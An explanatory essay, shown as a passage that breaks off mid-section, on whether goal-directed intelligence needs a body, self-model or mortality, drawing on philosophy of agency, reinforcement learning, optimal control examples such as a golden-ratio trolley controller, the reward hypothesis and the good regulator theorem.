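# Does goal-directed intelligence need a body, a self-model or mortality?

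## The question, and what "required" can mean

Goal-directed intelligence is the ability to adjust one's behavior to circumstances in ways that tend to bring about a particular outcome. Animals have it, people have a great deal of it, and some machines have at least a version of it. In animals it comes with a body, some sense of self, hunger, fear and eventual death. Many people also talk themselves through their plans in their heads. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about which of these features a system needs to pursue goals well, and which only reflect how goal-pursuing animals evolved.

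A thermostat, a chess program and a mouse looking for food all seem to pursue goals, though they have little in common when it comes to bodies, self-models or mortality. The thermostat switches the boiler on and off to keep the room at 20 degrees. The chess program answers whatever its opponent plays with moves that tend towards checkmate. If the mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, it goes for the cheese.

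| Feature | Thermostat | Chess program | Foraging mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A sensor and a switch | None that matters to its play | Yes |
| Self-model | None | Thin: its search covers its own later moves | Some, at least of its limbs and reach |
| Inner narration | None | None | None known |
| Hunger | None | None | Yes |
| Fear of death | None | None | Fear of predators, certainly |
| Mortality | It wears out | Its owner can delete it, or copy it | Yes |

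Some of these entries need explaining. A self-model is the part of an agent's model that describes the agent: its body, its abilities or its own future choices. A chess program that looks ahead alternates its own candidate moves with the opponent's replies, so it contains a crude description of its own future choices. The thermostat registers a gap between an actual and a desired level, which is formally similar to hunger, but the level describes the room, not the thermostat. The mouse clearly avoids cats, but it is much less clear whether it has any idea of death.

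If all three really pursue goals, then not every kind of goal pursuit requires hunger, fear or inner narration. A sceptic can answer that the thermostat and the program have goals only as a figure of speech, or that they have goals but we can learn nothing about a general intelligence from such narrow ones. Both answers depend on what an agent is.

### Agents, environments and reward

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores rather than correct answers. The agent is the part that chooses, and the environment is whatever it acts on and observes. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, which lies between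 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

Suppose the mouse is at a fork in the maze. Turning left gives it a crumb, worth a reward of 1, and ends the run. Turning right takes it through an empty passage, worth 0, to cheese worth 10. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, turning right returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning left returns 1, so the best policy is to turn right. If γ is below 0.1, the best policy is to turn left, though the maze and the food have not changed.

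A mouse new to the maze has to discover this, and the trouble is that the right turn itself pays nothing. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how one standard method, Q-learning, gets round the problem. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return that will follow each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken in the direction of an error:

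R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and each update corrects half the error. On the first run to the right, the turn at the fork produces no error, but the step to the cheese produces an error of 10, and its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the right turn produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25, already more than the crumb can ever be worth. The estimate for the turn now reflects the cheese it leads to. The procedure makes no reference to a body, a self or dying.

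Reward in this sense is a number and does not imply pleasure, though hunger may help set that number in animals. It is not settled that rewards can express every goal, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists that assumption among the field's dogmas. The word "optimiser" does not depend on the assumption, because it covers any system that selects actions by how well they score on some measure.

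### What makes a system an agent

Goal-directedness, as defined at the start, is a pattern in behaviour. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, argues that it does not presuppose a vital force or conscious intention. He interprets a goal as an attractor, a condition to which a system returns after disturbances. The attractor must be far from equilibrium, so the system needs energy to stay there. A heated room in winter therefore counts as goal-directed, while a marble at the bottom of a bowl does not.

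Many philosophers require more than this before they call something an agent, but Daniel Dennett required only a little more. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one traces the currents through the circuits. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that each part does its job. Good chess computers were already too complex for either method, so an opponent's best hope was to ask what a rational player with the computer's information and goals would do. This is the intentional stance, which Dennett also applied to the mouse between cat and cheese. He pointed out that the stance works regardless of what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious.

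An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. A lectern, for example, behaves just as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett (1981) raises this objection himself in *True Believers* and replies that attributing a desire to the lectern gives us no new predictions, whereas taking the stance towards animals and chess computers lets us make predictions we could not otherwise manage. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. He treats the thermostat as a degenerate case, with a handful of belief-like states that are hardly about heat at all, since the same device could control the water in a tank. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and the means to choose and buy its own fuel. As these links to the world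 multiply, it becomes harder to think of any other job the device could do, and easier to say that its states are about the temperature of a particular room. Dennett's additions are all forms of perception, knowledge and action, and do not include hunger or mortality.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this still credits the plain thermostat with too much, and his repair seems to me the right way to draw a lower boundary.

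Bennett argues that people should ascribe a goal only when it unifies behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical, one stimulus and one response fully describe what it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. But when an animal digs, stalks, climbs and waits, each in response to different signs, the only thing these behaviours share is that they tend to get it food. By this test, the mouse has goals but the thermostat doesn't.

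For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to produce its outputs. They must come from a learning process sensitive to their instrumental value, which lies in their effect on what the system sees next. A reinforcement learner qualifies because its outputs have such effects and it learns to exploit them, as the mouse did at the fork. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on labelled pictures, does not qualify. It learned, and it responds selectively to its surroundings, but its outputs don't affect what it sees next. The thermostat fails because it never learned anything. A chess program that only searches using rules its programmer supplied also fails, but one that learned from the results of its own games would qualify. Language models trained purely to predict text fail as AlexNet does, though further training in which their outputs change their later inputs could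 make them agents.

Butlin accepts that his emphasis on history has an odd consequence. A second system trained to copy a reinforcement learner's choices from examples may behave identically without being an agent. Dennett would treat the two alike, because his method relies only on behaviour. Butlin also concedes that his learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it.

Agents that plan rank higher on the scale. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it searches forward through a world model (internal information it can use to predict the effects of its actions). Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this describes only a sophisticated way of pursuing goals. In the tradition Dung follows, acting for reasons requires beliefs and typically the ability to reflect on one's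 reasons and endorse or reject them. Only this form of agency would then involve a kind of self-model.

Dung's own account replaces the boundary with a profile of five traits that a system can have to different degrees: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting and shaping its own behaviour), efficacy (affecting the world without a helper), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). The other four require some goal-directedness, and bacteria and chess engines both have that minimum. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move little but their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on everything else, and Dung counts them as agents. He treats agency as conceptually distinct from consciousness and from having evolved, but leaves open whether a full agent could in fact exist without consciousness.

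Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, add a different sort of condition, that a system's actions and goals depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They deliberately leave out life and consciousness. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, requires coherence. For example, an agent that wants both food and social standing must trade them off in a fairly stable way, or it will keep undoing its own work. A fixed table of priorities could provide that stability without a self-model.

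Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is a single answer. They argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, which causes one considers, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Behaviour alone cannot identify a system's goal, because every action is optimal if the reward is always zero. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof. Even if it holds, one can fix these choices, which make up the frame, and then ask what a system needs within it.

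### Four senses of "required"

A feature might be part of what it means to have a goal. Favouring some outcomes over others is one example, because nobody would say that something was pursuing a goal if it favoured no outcome over any other. Some philosophers make a much bolder conceptual claim, that only living beings have goals of their own. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, for instance, Barandiaran and Rama ground the norms of behaviour in an organism's self-maintenance.

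A claim about optimal performance is different, and mathematics can sometimes settle it. Suppose a lamp at the entrance to the maze shows which arm holds the cheese, but goes out before the mouse reaches the fork. If the cheese is equally often on either side, no policy can do better than chance without some memory of the lamp. The highest return therefore requires memory, whatever the mouse is made of.

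Practical need is about what a system requires when its data and computing power are limited. A table listing the best move for every chess position would allow perfect play without looking ahead, but it would be too large to build. A real chess program therefore needs a shortcut, such as search or a learned estimate of which positions are good, even though perfect play is possible in principle without one.

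A feature may also have been required for evolution to produce a goal-pursuer, because of how natural selection works rather than how goal pursuit works.

Anything conceptually required is also required in the other three senses, since what cannot exist cannot perform well or evolve. None of those three implies any of the others, but the word "needs" can hide a shift between them. For example, someone might argue that animals need to fear death because a lineage indifferent to predators would have died out, that a successful goal-pursuer therefore needs to fear death, and that a sufficiently capable machine will therefore fear it too. The first claim, about evolution, is probably true of animals that can fear anything, but the argument contains no support for the second, which is about performance.

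In his 1971 article, Dennett imagines a planet of unfamiliar creatures and says that we could estimate their goals from what they need to survive and propagate, provided that they evolved by natural selection. The chess computer in the same article gets its goals from the rules of chess, not from any need to survive. A machine may have good reasons to stay in operation as a means to some other end, but that claim needs a separate argument.

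People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that because an agent can be described without a certain feature, a good one could be built without it. Dung is careful about this when discussing consciousness, and the same care applies to bodies and self-models.

### Function, mechanism and felt quality

"Hunger" can mean at least three things: a signal that energy is running low, which makes food more worth pursuing; the neurons and hormones that carry this signal in a mammal; and the feeling of a hunger pang. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs down has the signal but carries it by entirely different means, and we have no particular reason to think that it feels a pang.

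Whether a goal-pursuer needs hunger depends on whether "hunger" means the signal to seek food, the neurons that produce it, or the pang. A foraging machine may well need something that does the signal's job, but it is hard to see why it would need the neurons. People disagree about whether it would need the pang, partly because it is unclear what the feeling adds to the signal, if anything. Fear can likewise mean the detection of danger, the circuits that detect it, or the feeling of dread.

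Dennett illustrates the difference between function and mechanism with a spark plug. Many different devices could serve as one and leave the engine running just as well, and someone who does not see this has not understood what an internal combustion engine is. Similarly, Bennett argues that no single chemical description covers exactly the episodes in which an animal seeks food, so a purely chemical account leaves out what they have in common. Mechanisms may still matter, because some functions may turn out to have only one workable mechanism.

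"Function" has a narrower use in biology, and Butlin relies on it. On the selected-effects theory, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that caused selection to preserve it. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart isn't an agent and has no goals, so selection can give a trait a function without giving it a goal. Likewise, a signal of low energy has a function in the animal, but the goal of eating belongs to the animal.

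### The argument from every known case

Before there were computers, every general intelligence that anyone had met had a body and was going to die. By general intelligence I mean here

 the ability to pursue many kinds of goal in many kinds of surroundings, which humans have in the highest degree and apes, crows and octopuses have in part. The inductive argument takes this record at face value. A pattern without a single exception, across so many species and so much time, is evidence that the features belong together, and the burden falls on whoever expects an intelligence without them.

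All known life shares one ancestry, so counting each species as an independent case overstates the evidence. Octopuses are the best candidate for an independent case. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had very little brain, so considerable intelligence seems to have evolved at least twice. But both times it evolved in animals that had already inherited bodies, metabolism and death.

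The shared process of selection is the more serious difficulty, and independent ancestry would not remove it. Dennett's creatures on the distant planet would have no relatives on Earth but would still have bodies, because natural selection there also works on things that multiply and decay. Every evolved intelligence will have a body whether or not general intelligence requires one. The observation that they all have bodies is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a person who started at even odds should stay there.

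Every intelligence in the record also had cells, and ribosomes to make its proteins, yet hardly anyone concludes that planning requires ribosomes. Anyone who singles out the body or mortality from these shared features must therefore have some further reason, and that reason needs examining.

A defender can make a better argument from natural selection, which tends to remove features that use resources without providing a benefit, as it did with the eyes of cave fish. The persistence of hunger and fear therefore suggests that they are useful. This is a fair inference about animals, but hunger is useful to them because they starve without food, so the inference does not carry over to a system that has no such need.

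Comparisons are more informative when the feature varies. Some people report little or no inner speech, and some live for years almost unable to move. How well they form and carry out plans gives us some evidence about the roles of narration and the body that we could not get by counting species that have bodies.

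## What optimal control and reinforcement learning ask of an optimiser

We can also study what goal pursuit requires without looking at animals, by stating the problem of choosing good actions mathematically and seeing what the solution refers to. Optimal control and reinforcement learning have both done this. Optimal control, a field of engineering, usually starts from a known model of the system to be steered, such as a robot arm, while reinforcement learning starts from experience. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treats them as complementary views of one subject because both rest on a recursion called the Bellman equation.

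### The control problem and the Bellman equation

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a system that has no randomness. Its dynamics are a rule

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

where xₖ is the state at step k (a description of the situation), uₖ is the action, and f gives the state that follows. Each step has a cost g(xₖ, uₖ), which is never negative. A controller carries out a policy μ, which assigns an action u = μ(x) to every state. Starting from x₀, the policy's total cost is

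J(x₀) = g(x₀, u₀) + γg(x₁, u₁) + γ²g(x₂, u₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which control engineers often set to 1. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so minimising total cost is equivalent to maximising return.

A maze with ten forks in a row, whose branches rejoin each time, has 1,024 routes but only ten points of decision. The Bellman equation takes advantage of this by replacing the comparison of whole routes with one comparison per state:

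J*(x) = min over u of { g(x, u) + γJ*(f(x, u)) }

J*(x) is the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from x. The equation holds because an optimal policy chooses the action that minimises the immediate cost plus the lowest total cost from the next state. For the mouse at the fork, the scores are rewards, so the minimum becomes a maximum and the fork's value is 9, the larger of its two returns.

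If an action can have several outcomes, one averages over them:

J*(x) = min over u of { g(x, u) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, u) J*(x′) }

The transition probability p(x′ | x, u) is the chance that action u in state x leads to state x′, and Σ sums over the possibilities.

The solution therefore refers to states, actions, transition probabilities and a score, with a discount factor to weight the score over time. These terms don't include a body, hunger, fear or inner narration, but any of these could be part of the states or actions, since Bertsekas stresses that those sets can be arbitrary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even allows for mental states, such as being unsure where an object is, and for actions that direct the agent's attention.

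The same chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. If the battery runs out during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1. A search on a high battery leaves it high 80% of the time, a search on a low battery runs it flat 40% of the time, and γ is 0.9. The Bellman equation then gives a value of 16.9 for a high battery and 15.3 for a low one, and the best action on a low battery is to recharge. If the designer removes the penalty for a rescue, the best action is to keep searching, because the rescuers recharge the battery at no loss to the score. The two-valued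 battery state and the rescue penalty do part of what hunger does, and including them does not change the Bellman equation.

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, do the same on a larger scale. Their simulated creature's internal condition and its surroundings form a single state, and the creature starts with no information about how either works.

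A state must meet one demanding requirement, the Markov property, which means it must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For the mouse that saw a lamp at the entrance, the state at the fork must therefore include which way the lamp pointed. The Bellman equation can leave out memory only because the state already contains whatever needs to be remembered.

### A controller that stores one number

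Suppose a trolley is at a distance x from a mark on the floor. An action u moves it by u, so the next state is x + u. The penalty at each step is x² for distance plus u² for effort, with no discounting.

If the starting distance doubles and every action doubles with it, every cost quadruples. This suggests that the lowest total cost has the form J*(x) = Px² for some number P. Putting that into the Bellman equation gives

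Px² = min over u of { x² + u² + P(x + u)² }

The expression in braces is smallest where its derivative with respect to u is zero:

2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px / (1 + P)

Substituting this action back in and dividing by x² leaves P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which rearranges to

P² − P − 1 = 0

This is the simplest case of the Riccati equation. *Beyond Test-Time Memory* (2026), which applies this kind of control to reasoning in language models, gives the general matrix version, and it reduces to the equation above when every coefficient is 1. The positive solution is P = 1.618, the golden ratio, and the best action is u = −0.618x.

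Each step therefore leaves 38.2% of the distance. From x = 10, the trolley moves to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56. The total cost is 1.618 × 10², or 161.8, compared with 166.7 for halving the distance each time and 200 for moving to the mark in one step.

The finished controller stores only the number −0.618. It reads the distance, multiplies it by this number and uses the result as its action. It does not store the dynamics, the costs, P, earlier readings, predictions, a description of itself or a separate record that its target is zero. Whoever solved the equation used most of this information, including the fact that an action of size u moves the trolley by u, which is a fact about the controller's own equipment. The solving procedure is an optimiser because it compares actions by their scores, whereas the controller behaves optimally without comparing any actions.

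The equation also has a negative solution, P = −0.618, which would mean u = 1.618x and would send the trolley from 10 to 26 to 69. A person would discard this solution because a sum of squares cannot be negative. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that every solution of the Riccati equation also satisfies the Bellman equation, including the useless ones. A learner that only made its estimates consistent with each other could therefore end up with a bad policy. Working backwards from a last step avoids this problem here. Starting with P = 0 and repeatedly replacing P with 1 + P/(1 + P) gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618.

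### Noisy sensing and the state estimate

The trolley's controller received the trolley's exact position. Suppose instead that the trolley is disturbed by random jolts and its sensor's distance readings contain random errors, each with a variance of 1. The standard remedy is the Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate of the state. It predicts the new state from the previous estimate and the action just taken, then shifts this prediction part of the way towards the sensor reading. How far it shifts depends on how reliable the predictions and readings are.

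With these variances the filter settles on a fraction of 0.618. If it predicts a distance of 4 and the sensor shows 5, the new estimate is 4 + 0.618 × 1 = 4.618, and the controller's action is −0.618 × 4.618 = −2.85. The golden ratio appears again because the variance of the prediction error also satisfies P² − P − 1 = 0. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) credits Kalman and Bucy with noticing that filtering and linear-quadratic control share a Riccati equation. The general form of the filter in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian noise (errors that follow a bell curve).

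In this example the controller multiplied the estimate by the same −0.618 as before, as if the estimate were exact. The separation principle guarantees that this is optimal. An engineer can design the controller as though there were no noise, design the filter without considering the costs, and connect the two. The guarantee requires linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a correct model, and Gaussian noise whose size the actions cannot change. The controller must also have its past readings and actions, or at least the filter's summary of them.

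Outside these conditions, acting on a single best guess can go badly wrong. If a mouse thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, heading for the average of the two would take it into the wall between them. It may do better to stop and sniff, but an agent that treats its best guess as certain has no reason to do so. Such problems call for a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that the classical results show one can build an optimal controller out of beliefs, but leave open whether every capable agent must have them.

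How much a state estimate is worth depends on the task. For the noisy trolley, the filter and controller together have an average cost of 2.24 per step. A controller with no memory that multiplies the latest reading by −0.41 has an average cost of 2.26, so the estimate reduces the cost by about 1%. Optimal control requires the estimate, but an engineer might reasonably leave it out. The estimate matters more for a puck on frictionless ice if the sensor shows the puck's position but not its speed. When the controller acts at regular intervals, no fixed multiple of the latest reading will bring the puck to rest, because a still puck and a moving one can give the same reading. The controller has to compare readings over time, and this comparison gives it an estimate of the speed, which the sensor doesn't measure.

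### Learning without a given model

Engineers who solve a Riccati equation already have the dynamics. A reinforcement learner usually does not, and Q-learning, the method by which the mouse learned about the fork, shows how it can manage without them. For the can-collecting robot, suppose that the current estimate for searching on a low battery is 2. The robot tries it, runs flat and gets the reward of −3. After the rescue its battery is high, and its best estimate for any action in that state is 5. With γ = 0.9, this one experience suggests a value of

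−3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5

If the robot corrects a tenth of the error, its estimate falls from 2 to 1.95.

This calculation doesn't use the probability of running flat. Bad outcomes lower the estimate each time they happen, so repeated updates average over the outcomes, as the Bellman equation does with explicit probabilities. In a problem with finitely many states and a separate estimate for every state and action, Q-learning converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. Sutton and Barto note that an agent with the correct values can then choose optimal actions without knowing what those actions lead to.

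Q-learning is model-free, because the agent never learns to predict the next state. A model-based agent either learns such predictions or receives them from its designer, and uses them to plan. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) say that a trained model-free agent looks up the action for its present situation without reflection. They argue that it can still act with intent, much as people do when they act out of habit. They also observe that model-free learning works well only where experience is easy to gather, and that the distinction between the two kinds of agent is becoming less clear as more systems combine both approaches.

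A model-free learner needs more experience than a model-based one to adapt when the world changes, which is a problem if each trial uses scarce energy. Suppose the mouse has learned the maze perfectly, with estimates of 9 for the right turn and 1 for the left, and the experimenter then removes the cheese for good. A model-based mouse finds the dish empty, corrects that entry in its map, recalculates the value of the fork and turns left on the next run. A model-free mouse that corrects half of each error must lower its estimate for the last step before its estimate for the right turn can fall. After each successive run, its estimate for the right turn is 9, 6.75, 4.5, 2.81, 1.69 and 0.98, so it makes six fruitless trips before it turns left. Both mice end up with the best policy, but a model-free mouse with only enough energy for five trips would starve before it got there.

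### Where the agent ends

In reinforcement learning, the boundary between agent and environment usually lies inside a person's skin or a robot's casing. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A person can decide to lift a heavy box and find that their arms are too weak, so muscles are part of the environment, as are the skeleton and sense organs. The stomach is too, because a person cannot fill it at will.

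The reward also lies outside the agent, even when something inside the animal's head produces it, because the reward defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary limits only what the agent controls. The agent may still understand what lies outside it, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

The line between agent and environment can be drawn in more than one place. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, or choices of destination. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, notes that one can often count a step that prepares the agent's inputs as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the choice changes the value functions. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line can move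 as an agent's control and understanding grow.

The standard framework therefore treats an animal's body as the nearest part of the agent's environment, which the agent has to learn about and cope with like the rest. An agent in a mouse, whose nearest surroundings are muscle and bone, faces the same kind of problem as an agent in a simulated market.

The agent's side of the line contains only a policy and whatever updates it, with no physical parts. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, explains that the world can send such an agent observations but can't kill it or alter how it thinks. By contrast, a real robot can drop an anvil on its own head, and a real person can eat a mushroom that changes how their brain processes everything. The framework can represent death in a limited way, as an absorbing state where nothing more happens and all later rewards are zero. In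 its usual form, it can't represent an anvil that leaves the agent running but thinking badly. The theory assumes that the agent's own machinery is invulnerable, so one can't cite the theory as evidence that the machinery doesn't matter.

### Whether every goal is a reward

All of this supposes that a goal can take the form of a score for each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis generalises the supposition: everything that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the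 ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the ranking either places one higher or treats them as equal.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
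- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that experience.

Some ordinary goals don't fit the hypothesis. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fares as possible, with an expected number of near misses of at most one a day. It prefers a cautious plan with 4 fares and no near misses a day to a reckless plan with 20 fares and two near misses. Now suppose a coin toss determines each morning whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked. The reckless plan then averages 10 fares and one near miss, which is within the limit, and the cautious plan averages 2 fares. The company now prefers the reckless plan, which violates independence.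 Bowling and colleagues use a similar abstract example to show that hard constraints don't always fit the hypothesis.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. If an agent has just received a random reward of 0 or 1 and wants its total to vary as little as possible, it should pick whichever reward it didn't get, so its best action depends on its history. Bowling and colleagues trace this to a failure of the fifth condition and fix the problem by adding the earlier reward to the state. Without the fifth condition, a reward can still represent any ranking that meets the other four, but calculating that reward may require the agent's entire history.

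Abel and colleagues regard the conditions as a real restriction on which goals a designer can express. The conditions rule out values that a person cannot compare, which is how some philosophers see justice and mercy, and values with no common scale. On another reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to follow a fixed rule of behaviour, a designer can give +1 for every action that matches the rule and −1 for every action that doesn't. Finding a reward that fits a system's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the system has a goal.

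An optimiser can also do without rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, so that it uses a utility function to rank whole histories that contain no reward signal. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues applies whether the ranking is the agent's or its designer's, so it can't show whether a machine trained on someone else's reward has a goal of its own.

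### From "absent from the equations" to "not needed"

The trolley controller behaves optimally without hunger, fear, inner narration or a description of itself, so not every optimal controller needs these features. We can infer little from this example about harder tasks, and even less about how an agent could acquire a good policy.

Sutton and Barto say that solving the Bellman equation exactly depends on accurately known dynamics, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. These conditions rarely all hold. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Real agents have to approximate the solution, and the equation doesn't specify which approximations will work.

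AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a neural network that learned from self-play to propose a move instantly in any position. According to Bertsekas, those moves are too inaccurate to use directly, so the program searches many moves ahead before it plays. The search greatly improves its play, although the Bellman equation does not include searching ahead. An ideal player with a complete table of moves would not need search, but AlphaZero does. Real agents could likewise turn out to need a self-model or inner narration, even though the equation includes neither.

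Hunger might also be useful as an intermediate signal. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learner little information, and intermediate signals can speed up learning. But Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Such signals help a limited learner only while they lead it towards the real goal, and an ideal solver would not need them.

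The trolley problem is easy to learn as well as to solve, because there is only one number to find. An agent could try different multiples of x, keep whichever scores best on the objective, and arrive near −0.618 without solving the Riccati equation. Larger linear systems can be harder, as the title of *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) indicates. Even with the trolley, trial and error can cause damage. A learner that tries −2.5x sends the trolley from 10 to −15 to 22.5, further from the target each time, and on a real floor it would soon hit a wall. Someone solving the equation on paper makes their mistakes before anything moves, but an agent that learns by acting may break its equipment before it has learned enough to protect it.

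## When a capable agent must model its environment

The trolley controller works without a model of anything, but more capable agents may need one. Several theorems show what an agent must know about its surroundings to perform at a given level.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), published a paper titled with its claim, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

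Suppose half the days outside a greenhouse are cold and half are hot. A regulator that heats the greenhouse on cold days and opens the vents on hot ones keeps it mild every day, so the entropy of its temperature is zero. If the regulator heats on only half of the cold days, the greenhouse is mild 75% of the time and cold 25%, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. In general, mixing several responses to the same state never does better than the best single response, so there is always a best regulator that responds to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses mirror the system's states, at least coarsely. They concluded that designing a regulator should begin with building a model.

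Some of the best regulators vary their response to the same situation. If the greenhouse has two equally good heaters, alternating between them works as well as always using one. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. Their proof therefore covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

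The word "model" causes more trouble. Suppose the greenhouse has shutters that keep it mild in any weather. A regulator that closes them every day works as well as any regulator could. Its response is a fixed function of the weather, but that function is constant, so nobody could learn from it whether today is hot or cold, let alone what tomorrow will bring. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*, and they don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. The objection seems decisive. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator gains nothing by being erratic, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

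### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a stricter result in control engineering in 1976. Their result, as summarised in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), is that a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them.

Suppose the floor under the trolley slopes slightly, so that the trolley rolls 1 unit to the right at every step in addition to any movement the controller causes. The old rule, u = −0.618x, no longer brings it to the mark. The trolley comes to rest 1.618 units too far to the right, where the correction balances the slope (0.618x = 1). A stronger correction would shrink this error but never remove it.

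The usual remedy is an integrator, a running total z of all the distances so far. The new rule is

u = −0.618x − 0.1z

While the trolley is to the right of the mark, the total grows and the controller pushes harder. The total stops changing only when the distance is zero, so the trolley can rest only at the mark. If it starts there, it drifts to 1.43, turns back, and is within 0.01 of the mark after twenty steps. By then the total is close to 10, and a tenth of that matches the slope's push of 1.

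Suppose a controller must hold a trolley at a mark on a sloping floor, and its only input is the trolley's distance from the mark. Once the trolley is at the mark, the input is zero however steep the floor is, yet the controller must push back with a force of 1 on this floor and 2 on a floor twice as steep. It therefore has to hold a number that stays constant while the input is zero. The slope's push is also constant, so the controller contains a copy of the process that disturbs the trolley. On the deck of a ship that rolls at a steady rhythm, the controller would need an internal oscillation with that rhythm.

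A designer who knew the slope beforehand could add a fixed push of −1, but the error would return as soon as the slope changed. The principle applies to controllers that must exactly cancel every disturbance of a given type, using only the error as input. Ruffini also stresses that the classical proof covers linear systems, and that nonlinear versions need further structural conditions. Even where the principle holds, the controller only has to model the disturbance, and ours models only constant pushes.

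### Agents with many goals

A regulator has one job, but Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must know if it can pursue many different goals. They had in mind the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from constant sensing and acting with no internal representation.

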